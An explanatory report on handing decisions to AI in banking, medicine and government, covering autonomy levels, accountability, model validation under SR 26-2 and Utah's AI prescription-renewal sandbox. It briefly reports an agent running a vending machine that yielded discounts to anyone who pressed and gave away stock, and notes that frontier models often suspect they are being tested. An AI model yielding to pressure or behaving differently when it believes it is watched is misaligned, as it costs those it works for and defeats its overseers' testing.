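# Delegating decisions to AI in regulated industries: accountability, validation and who should be trusted to decide

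## What it means to let an AI system decide

Banks, insurers, health services and governments decide who gets a loan, whose treatment is covered and who receives a benefit. In regulated industries, the law holds someone answerable for such decisions. Software has helped to make them for decades, but organisations now let AI systems do more of the work and sometimes make the decision. Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting its output take effect unless someone intervenes. The organisation then needs a way to know whether the system decides well enough, and someone must still answer for its bad decisions.

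The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to study how AI would affect retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sorts uses of AI into five levels of autonomy, according to how much the AI system does before a human acts. The scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). An AI agent is a system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Each level is named after the human's role, which can be confusing. At the "consultant" level, the AI system leads the work and consults the human.

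### One loan application, five ways

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a bank for £12,000 to replace her van. The bank employs an underwriter to judge whether applicants are likely to repay.

1. Operator. The underwriter does the work and uses AI as a tool. He has it summarise two years of bank statements, then weighs the risk himself and decides.
2. Collaborator. The two share the job. The AI system drafts a forecast of the plumber's income, he corrects its assumption about the winter months, it recalculates, and he decides.
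3. Consultant. The AI system runs the assessment, asks him how to treat an unusual payment, and recommends a loan at a given rate. He still decides.
4. Approver. The AI system assesses the application, sets the rate and prepares the contract. It then stops for his signature.
5. Observer. The AI system lends or refuses by itself, within limits that the bank set in advance. The underwriter watches approval rates and defaults, and steps in if they leave the agreed range. Nobody reads the plumber's application unless she complains.

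The same model could be used at all five levels. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action or let a modest one run unattended on a simple task. The two versions of the scale differ at the highest level. In Feng and colleagues' version, the observer has only an emergency switch that stops everything, but Mills's observer can intervene when results stray. At a bank, the first observer could only halt all lending, while the second could correct a single refusal.

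Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. Many simple loans are already assessed automatically, and he sees little effect on autonomy when a bank adds AI to that process, because the staff's work hardly changes. The bank had long since delegated the decision to a fixed set of rules. Using AI does change how hard the decision is to test and explain.

Mills does not expect every use of AI to reach the top of the scale. He expects routine and reversible tasks to go furthest, and tasks that matter a lot to a customer to keep more human approval. He advises the FCA to go as far as consultant and approver, but no further, in its own supervision of firms (Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026).

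### When a recommendation becomes a decision

On paper, the bank hands the decision on the plumber's loan to the AI system only at the fifth level. Below that, a human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. But if that person nearly always agrees with the system, the plumber will nearly always get the same answer she would have got without a reviewer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that reviewers will at some point stop exercising independent judgment and rubber-stamp what the system suggests.

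A high rate of agreement between human reviewers and an AI system doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because careful reviewers will also agree with a very good system most of the time. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 applications and gets 20 wrong. One underwriter reads carefully and overturns 15 decisions, all of them errors. Another is in a hurry and overturns 15 more or less at random. Both agree with the system 98.5% of the time, but the first leaves only 5 wrong decisions. The second will, on average, correct 0.3 of an error and spoil 14.7 sound decisions, which leaves about 34 wrong, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed the system's decisions.

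Human review should be judged by the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches, but lenders will find that share hard to calculate. When a borrower defaults, the bank learns that it should have refused the loan, but it never sees whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

According to Mills, it will not be enough for firms to say that a person remains in the loop. They will have to specify what that person is supposed to do, what information he gets, when he can intervene and how the firm records his objections. A reviewer with too many files, or too little information about each, contributes little beyond a signature.

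### Who answers, and to whom

In everyday speech, "accountable" is mostly a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. His earlier article, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

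In the plumber's loan, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a court, the FCA or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints). Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition applies easily to companies too.

Bovens's definition excludes much of what organisations call accountability. A bank that publishes a description of its lending model is being transparent, but no particular forum is questioning it. A manager who caps the size of the loans the system may grant is controlling it beforehand, whereas accountability comes mainly afterwards. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise it is only handing over information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone.

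Being accountable for an outcome is also different from causing it. The model may have caused the plumber's refusal, since a different model would have led to an approval, but no forum can summon a model. Conversely, a manager may have to answer for a system that her predecessor bought. Establishing causes is one step in holding someone to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen in listing it alongside judging the conduct and punishing improper conduct.

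Legal liability is the further question of whether the law makes someone pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for an agent's acts or a machine's failure depends on which risks a person could foresee and what precautions they took. The bank could therefore owe the FCA a full explanation of a bad refusal but owe the plumber no compensation.

In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what or whom to ask. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. AI adds contributors outside the organisation. The company that trained a bank's model knows its weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know those weaknesses.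 *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that rules which rely on providers to disclose such information do not adequately solve the problem.

### What makes an industry regulated

In a regulated industry, a firm needs a licence to operate, a supervisor watches how it does the work, and the firm owes duties that it cannot sign away by contract. In Britain, a firm that carries on certain financial activities as a business needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), whatever technology it uses. A bank may buy its lending model from a supplier, and may sue the supplier if the model fails, but it remains responsible to the FCA for the outcome. Government agencies fit this pattern less neatly because they hold no licence. Statutes give them their powers and duties, and courts, auditors and parliaments supervise them.

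The boundary also affects customers. Mills reports that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress. A bank's customer who received the same bad advice could go to an ombudsman.

General AI law has not yet replaced sector-specific rules. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

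Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. The first is the business itself, here the lending department, which takes the risk and has to manage it. The second is risk control and compliance, which sets limits and challenges the lenders' choices. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. Mills expects AI to work in all three lines. A bank could then have one AI system granting loans, another monitoring it and a third helping to audit the monitoring, and he warns that this calls for stronger evidence of control.

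### The argument for delegating and the argument against

The main argument for delegation is that machines can be more accurate, more consistent and much cheaper than people. If a system predicts repayment better than underwriters do, keeping underwriters in charge means more bad loans and more unfair refusals. Feng and colleagues think it may be possible to show that human intervention makes the result worse for some tasks, for instance where the information is too complex for the user to follow, but a developer would have to demonstrate this. Mills cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell by a factor of 280, though firms' total spending on AI appears to be rising as they use more of it.

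Consistency is the weakest of these claims for the newest systems. A fixed scoring formula treats identical applications the same way, but a large language model may not, and a bank may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. If many lenders use similar models, Mills notes, they could all withdraw from the same group of customers, and trying another bank would not help the plumber.

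The best-known argument against letting computers make decisions appears on a page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training course: "A computer can never be held accountable", and therefore must never make a management decision. The page's origin is hard to confirm. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), someone found it among their father's work papers, a flood later destroyed it, and IBM's archivists could not find another copy.

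The premise that an AI system cannot be held accountable holds up well on Bovens's definition. A system can produce text that looks like a justification, but fining or dismissing it would not be a meaningful sanction. The conclusion that it should not decide also assumes that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Organisations have never worked that way. Ministers answer for officials they have never met, and banks have long answered for their scoring formulas. Some regulators seem content with this separation. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop.

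A better objection is that the person held accountable for the system's decisions may not be able to understand or control them. Reed and colleagues say that regulation assumes the people in charge know the risks of what they do and can control them. An agent that chooses its own methods weakens both assumptions. A bank executive who cannot find out why the system refused the plumber can still lose her job over the refusal, but she cannot explain it, and explaining decisions is a large part of accountability. The strength of this objection depends on the system and how well the bank has tested it, and it barely applies to a scoring formula with twelve inputs.

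### How capable AI agents are in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more. The usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. Mills quotes METR figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are no longer hard enough.

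None of this shows that an agent can run a lending department. A bank could not accept a 50% success rate, and METR stresses that its tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Agents did worse on messier work. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 example in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found good suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation. Newer models are considerably stronger, but customers will still press them for concessions, and borrowers have more to gain from doing so than office staff do.

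Mills reports that more than half of the financial firms in recent industry surveys are piloting or using AI agents, mostly for limited tasks and under human oversight.

### Three questions for any handover

The first question is what evidence the organisation relied on when it handed the decision over. General ability counts for little here, and the bank would want results on applicants like its own, including unusual ones such as the self-employed. To collect such evidence, Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent with no human help, then adding help step by step until it reaches a required success rate. The amount of help it needs indicates how much autonomy it can handle.

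Someone has to validate the system, which means independently testing whether the model works as intended and where it doesn't. Someone also has to monitor it after launch, because borrowers and the economy change. It matters whether the people doing these checks can get a bad model changed or can only report the problem.

The last question is what the organisation must be able to justify, and to whom. The plumber wants to know why she in particular was turned down. Her bank's supervisor is more likely to ask how the bank satisfied itself that the system was fit to lend, and a court may ask whether the refusal was lawful. A record that satisfies one of them can be useless to another, so the bank has to know which questions it will have to answer before it decides what the system should store.

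## How banks validate the models they rely on

In April 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on managing the risks of the models banks use. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Supervisors in other countries wrote similar guidance, as the consultancy CRA recounts in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

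On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is shorter and leaves more to the banks. But it keeps the main ideas of the 2011 guidance, which are still the best starting point for understanding what validation involves.

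### Which models matter

The agencies define a model as any complex quantitative technique that uses statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The software that estimates whether the plumber will repay her van loan is a model. A spreadsheet that adds up her monthly bills isn't one, and neither is a rule that refuses every applicant under 18.

Model risk is the potential for a model, or a decision based on it, to cost the bank money. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say this risk depends on inherent risk, exposure, purpose and use. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity and the gaps in its data. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can often measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. Models used to meet regulatory requirements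 or manage the bank's financial risks generally rank as riskier. Use is what staff do with the output, which may differ from what the developers intended.

A model's exposure and purpose together determine its materiality, which determines how much scrutiny it should get. Suppose the plumber's bank has one model that approves loans in a £3 billion portfolio, another that calculates the capital it must hold against a £50 million portfolio, and a third that chooses which customers receive a leaflet about savings accounts. The lending model is material because of its exposure. The capital model covers far less money, but its regulatory purpose can still make it material. The bank may decide that the leaflet model is immaterial, even if it is technically the weakest of the three. The bank then needs only to keep that model on a list, watch its performance and notice if anyone starts using it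 for something more important.

### What validators test

Developers first test a model on borrowers whose records they did not use to build it, and on data from a later period than the training data. Validators then review that work and run their own tests.

Validators begin with conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits the job. For the lending model, a validator would look at how the developers chose their data and what they assumed about, for example, the winter income of self-employed people. When a machine-learning model has no simple theory to examine, the agencies accept that validators may learn more by measuring which inputs drive its output or by comparing it with another model.

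Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. In monitoring, the bank continues the checks while it uses the model. If performance worsens, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or adjust its output with an overlay.

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow exceptions in urgent cases, when the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. CRA advises banks to keep these exceptions rare and to set a deadline for finishing the validation.

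### When 520 borrowers default instead of 400

Suppose the lending model predicts that 4% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, but 520 default instead of the expected 400. Some variation is due to chance, so the validator has to work out whether chance could explain the 120 extra defaults.

If each borrower defaults independently of the others, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of loans and p is the predicted default rate. Here the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 19.6, so the result is 6.1 standard deviations above the prediction. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million years of lending, so the validator would conclude that the model is wrong.

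But a recession can push many borrowers into default at once. If defaults have the same small correlation ρ for every pair of borrowers, the standard deviation becomes √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]). With a correlation of 0.001, it rises from 19.6 to 65, and the extra 120 defaults are only 1.8 standard deviations above the prediction. With a correlation of 0.01, it rises to 197, and 520 defaults would be an ordinary result. These small correlations have a large effect because 10,000 borrowers form about 50 million pairs. The same number of defaults can therefore be overwhelming evidence against a model or hardly any, depending on how correlated the bank assumes defaults are, which it cannot test from that number alone.

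When more borrowers default than a model predicted, a validator would look at where the extra defaults came from. If they are spread across all kinds of borrower, and other lenders had a similar year, the economy is the likely cause. If most came from customers the bank had only recently begun to serve, the model probably underestimates their risk. The validator would also check what the model was supposed to predict. A long-run average default rate of 4% can be right even if the rate is higher in one year, but a forecast of 4% for that year was wrong.

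A model can predict the total number of defaults correctly and still misjudge the risk of different groups of borrowers. Suppose it predicts 360 defaults among 9,000 employees and 40 among 1,000 self-employed borrowers, and the actual numbers are 300 and 100. Both totals are 400, but the model overstates the risk of the employees and badly understates that of the self-employed. A model that gave every applicant a 4% chance of default could also get the total right, but it wouldn't help a bank choose between applicants.

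### Accurate models in the wrong job

The agencies warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Suppose the lending model correctly predicts that 4% of borrowers will default within a year. The bank then introduces a five-year loan and sets the interest rate as if 4% were the risk over all five years. If 4% of the remaining borrowers default each year, about 18.5% will have defaulted after five years (1 − 0.96⁵). On 10,000 loans, that is roughly 1,850 defaults when the bank expected 400. A validator who checked the model's one-year predictions would have been right to pass it, because the error was in how the bank used them.

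To prevent this, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest that banks analyse a new use and its limitations before applying an existing model to it. This requires someone to notice that the use is new, which is easier if the developers wrote down what the model was for.

Banks should also assess the risk of their models together, because several may share the same data or assumptions. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander describe how every component of a lending system can pass its own check while the system as a whole disadvantages a group (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026). In their example, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the bank is less certain about one group because its members have thin credit files. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty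 from an applicant's estimated score. If the pass mark is 600, an applicant with an estimate of 620 and a penalty of 10 gets a loan, while one with the same estimate and a penalty of 40 does not. Each component still passes its check, which requires only that applicants with the same final score get the same decision.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present this as a problem of many AI agents working together, but a single model with the same penalty would produce it too. The fault in this example lies with the check. Comparing approval rates between the two groups would have revealed the gap.

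### Who can get a model changed

Good tests achieve little if the lending department can ignore the results, so the agencies ask for effective challenge. This is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", as the law firm Orrick explains in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

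If the validator reports the 520 defaults and the head of lending blames a bad year, the validator must know enough statistics to show that the excess came from one type of customer. It helps if her bonus doesn't depend on how much the bank lends. She also needs the authority, or a boss with the authority, to stop the bank using the model for those customers until the developers have fixed it.

The 2011 guidance discussed in detail separate reporting lines, validators' pay and their explicit authority to challenge developers. According to SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on organisational structure. This is partly reasonable, because a separate department without the right skills will not find much. The agencies still ask for sufficient independence and warn about conflicting incentives between developers and validators, but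 they have made that independence harder for an outsider to verify. An examiner can tell from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of lending, but has to read the validation and understand the model to judge its rigour.

Internal audit, the third line of defence, assesses whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. It generally does not repeat the validators' tests. CRA expects auditors to spend less time retesting models and more time checking whether the validators could force a change.

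### What the agencies relaxed in 2026

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under the old guidance, according to Orrick. Smaller banks may still find it relevant if they use many models or complex ones. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. Banks had complained that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for small banks.

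The definition of a model has also narrowed. A method must now be complex to count as a model, and one that rests only on mathematical theory no longer qualifies. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. CRA thinks the change may exclude k-means clustering, a common technique for sorting customers into groups. It may also exclude some of the fixed rules that banks have used to automate simple loans, even though those rules decide who gets money. CRA reminds banks that leaving a tool off the list of models does not remove its risk.

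The current guidance also omits much of the earlier practical detail, including the discussion of override analysis, which is the study of cases in which staff overruled a model. Banks can still do this analysis, and it is one of the few ways they can learn whether their human reviewers improve on the model.

The change with the widest reach may be the agencies' statement that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors therefore will not criticize a bank just for skipping a recommended test, but they can step in if the untested model leads to reckless lending.

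This weakens accountability as Bovens defines it, because the supervisor can still ask about validation but a poor answer has fewer consequences. It probably also weakens validators' influence inside the bank. Under SR 11-7, a validator could warn colleagues that examiners would object to a missing test. Now she has to persuade them that the test is worth doing. Banks could respond by dropping pointless paperwork or by dropping tests they need, and it is too early to tell which will be more common.

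Purchased models are a partial exception to the loosening. CRA thinks the agencies now have stricter expectations for these models, because they want banks to understand a model's design, development data and performance even when the supplier keeps the code secret. Small banks have little power to demand this information from a large supplier. However, the agencies describe this understanding as sound practice, and it is no more enforceable than the rest of the guidance. The agencies are also working on separate guidance about suppliers, and in November 2026 they extended the public comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

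### The footnote on generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and says that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The agencies therefore expect banks to govern these systems but do not specify how.

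The boundary will be awkward in practice because, as CRA points out, agents often contain traditional models. If an agent handles the plumber's application, the guidance covers the model that calculates her credit score but not the agent itself, which gathers her documents, chooses which figures to give the model and sends her the refusal. An error in choosing the figures would do as much damage as an error in the score.

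CRA defends the exclusion, arguing that simply declaring the old principles applicable would have given banks little practical help. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out the problems of agentic AI on their own. Both points are fair, because validation methods for agents are immature, and the exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems they find hardest to understand.

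The agencies meant the gap to be temporary. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance in April, they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request asks the public for evidence before regulators write rules. CRA described the request as planned in July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

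By June 2026, examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that its members' examiners may use, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so these materials will reach many banks that are too small to fall under SR 26-2.

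On 4 November the OCC published its own framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following a presidential executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, whether or not they outperform people. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. Examiners may classify a system by those consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a better test than complexity of what needs checking, and they would bring back some of the simple tools that the April definition excludes.

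The framework creates no new requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may find the principles of model risk management useful for agents and may adapt them to systems that change quickly, give varying outputs or depend on a supplier's updates. Even so, banks will usually prepare answers to the questions examiners are likely to ask, and those questions may in time work much like a standard. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. This disclosure falls short of Mills's standard for human oversight because it doesn't include what the reviewer checked.

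### Britain, Canada and Europe's drug factories

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, sets out its approach in SS1/23, a statement that has applied since May 2024. One of its five principles is independent validation. CRA reports that Britain and Canada are explicitly including AI in their guidance on models, while the United States seems likely to write a separate standard for generative AI and agents. Canada's definition of a model is especially broad and covers almost any algorithm that turns data into an output. An agent that refused the plumber would count as a model for the supervisor in Toronto but not in Chicago.

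In 2025 the European Commission proposed a stricter approach for medicine manufacturing in Annex 22, a draft addition to its manufacturing rules. For critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allowed only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. This excluded generative models from critical uses. Under such a rule, manufacturers know which models they may use, and they never have to validate the systems that are hardest to validate for the tasks where mistakes matter most. However, they could not use a generative model for a critical task even if it proved better than the permitted alternatives.

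CRA recommends that international banks keep a single list of all their models and AI systems, with the purpose of each and the people it affects. Banks can then match the list to each country's rules.

### Why AI agents are harder to validate

Traditional validation assumes that a model will return the same number each time it receives the same data, so validators can rerun the developers' tests and see whether the results agree. A generative model may give a different answer each time even when it is working properly. *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article from Informa Connect, which runs conferences for risk managers, recommends running the system repeatedly on a fixed set of cases and reporting how much the results vary.

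The article's example is a system with an average score of 0.88 for faithfulness, roughly how closely a text sticks to its source documents. The required score is 0.85, and the standard deviation over twenty runs is 0.04. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than a fifth of the runs fall below 0.85, even though the average passes. In the example, failures go to a human reviewer, so a lot depends on how good that review is.

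Ruling out serious but rare errors takes many tests. If an agent makes no such error in n independent tests, a validator can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, calculates that twelve error-free tests still allow an error rate of about 22%, and that lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 error-free tests. Ten variations on one loan application do not count as ten independent tests because their results are correlated, much as defaults are among borrowers in the same recession.

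Most banks will also rent their agents' underlying models from suppliers, who can change a model, its safety filters or its default settings without telling anyone. A bank that validates once a year could spend months relying on a model it has never tested. Informa Connect lists events that should trigger a new validation, including a new version from the supplier, a change to the bank's instructions to the model, and a system approved for drafting that starts to inform decisions. The bank has to notice these events first, and one way is to run the same test cases every week and investigate when the results shift. The supplier also keeps the training data and the model's inner workings to itself, so the bank can do little to examine conceptual soundness and must rely mostly on comparing inputs with outputs.

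Many tasks also have no single right answer to compare the output with. Two good summaries of the plumber's bank statements could differ in almost every sentence. One might mention that her largest customer pays late, and the other that her income falls in winter. Validators often use a second AI model to grade such texts, but it may be prone to the same errors as the first, and a change to the grader can be mistaken for a change in the system being tested. Informa Connect therefore advises banks to validate the grader as well, by comparing its marks with those of human experts.

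An agent's test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour at work, because frontier models often suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

Because an AI agent can take actions as well as write text, the bank has to test the whole system around it, including the documents it can read, the tools it can use and the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes. An agent that misreads a bank statement does limited damage if it can only draft a memo, but more if it can send the applicant a refusal.

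### Using AI to validate models

AI agents can read a developer's documents, run tests and draft findings, so they could also help validate models. Ahmadi Achachlouei notes that SR 26-2 leaves it to banks to control such agents, although the guidance still covers the models the agents would help validate.

The paper, published in November 2026, proposes a way to measure whether an agent adds anything. To introduce an agent, a bank usually has to digitise its records and automate its routine tests, and those steps find errors even without the agent. Comparing the agent with the old manual process would credit it with all of the improvement. Ahmadi Achachlouei instead compares two versions of the same automated process, one with no language model and one with a single task added for an agent. The agent gets credit for finding a fault only if the automatic tests missed it. The agent may never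 waive a test or approve a model.

To test the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit scorecard and planted five faults in them. The automatic tests expose three. In one version, a wrong weight raises an applicant's score from 536 to 561, above the pass mark of 550, so the applicant is approved instead of refused. Finding the other two faults takes more judgement. In one, the developer claims in a note that the predictions are acceptable, but one group of borrowers had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. If defaults are independent, that is more than five standard deviations above the prediction. In the other, a study of one of the model's inputs omits evidence of how that input affects different groups.

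No AI agent took part. The paper scores five scripted sets of responses, one ideal and four with a deliberate flaw:

| Scripted behaviour | Cases judged correctly | Planted faults found | Faults found that the automatic tests missed | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats what the automatic tests report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
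| Asks for more evidence in every case | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 harmless differences reported |
| Believes whatever the developer wrote | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false claims endorsed |

All four flawed scripts get identical, respectable-looking scores on the two ordinary measures, even though the automatic tests had already found every fault the scripts reported. The stricter scoring distinguishes them. Ahmadi Achachlouei then added a check on each group's defaults to the automatic tests. The score of the script that only repeats the tests' findings rose to five cases out of six, although the script itself had not changed.

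Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote the faults, the scripts and the rules for marking them, so the results show that the scoring can detect flaws its designer had in mind. They don't show how well real agents validate models. Ahmadi Achachlouei also reports that earlier versions of the test passed all of their own checks, 62 out of 62 in one case, but still had defects that would have distorted the results. In the version that passed all 62, an agent's missing or invalid answers were left out of the calculation instead of being counted as failures.

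An agent would also have to save enough of the validators' time to pay for itself. If it has $100,000 in fixed costs and costs $100 to run per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, it must save about 67 hours per validation to break even over ten validations, but only 14 over fifty. The time people spend checking the agent's work has to be subtracted from the hours saved. Large banks with many similar models are more likely to benefit because they can spread the fixed costs over more validations.

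As a next step, Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes a pilot with a real agent. The agent would review two versions of each of twelve cases, and two validators would score its work independently. Even if the agent made no serious errors in any of the twelve cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 22%.

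## Prescription renewals in Utah: handing over a decision in stages

People who take the same medicine for years still need a licensed clinician to renew the prescription periodically. In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would take over some of these renewals. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

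Banks generally validate a model before they use it, but Utah chose to collect most of its evidence by using the system on real patients. Physicians would check every renewal at first and fewer as the results came in.

### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. It got one through a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators temporarily waive particular rules so that a firm can test a product under supervision. Britain's FCA popularised the idea in 2016, and Arizona and Texas now have sandboxes for AI. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run its sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it cannot grant an exemption unless the agency that regulates the profession also signs.

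The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. In it, the state's Division of Professional Licensing makes two main promises. It will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI system renews prescriptions within the agreed limits. It also will not discipline a physician for being the named prescriber on those renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or with other clinicians.

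The second promise weakens one of the state's main assurances. The office tells the public that every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, so a practitioner is accountable for it, and that the licensing standards for physicians are unchanged. The standards remain in the statute, but the division has agreed not to enforce them against a physician who only lends her name to the system's decisions. In Bovens's terms, one forum has given up its power to impose consequences. The courts keep theirs, since the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact.

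The office is itself accountable to the Utah Legislature, which requires it to report before 30 November each year on the sandbox's findings and on any laws it recommends changing.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a man in rural Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. He opens an account on Doctronic's website, proves his identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle. The system checks that the name on the label matches his, then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If his doctor has recently changed the dose, the system escalates the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It then compares his answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. He can ask for a physician at any point, and so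 can his pharmacist, who can see that an AI system produced the renewal.

The agreement limits the system to renewing about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. None is a controlled substance, the legal category that includes opioids and other drugs that can be abused. The system may not start a treatment or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals patients must see a clinician in person or by video.

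Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which the company's founders co-wrote. The AI system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are good, but they come from patients with new complaints. Renewal is a different task because it depends on whether an existing treatment still suits a patient whose kidney function, weight or other medicines may have changed.

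### Three phases

In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the system sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and examine the whole system once a year.

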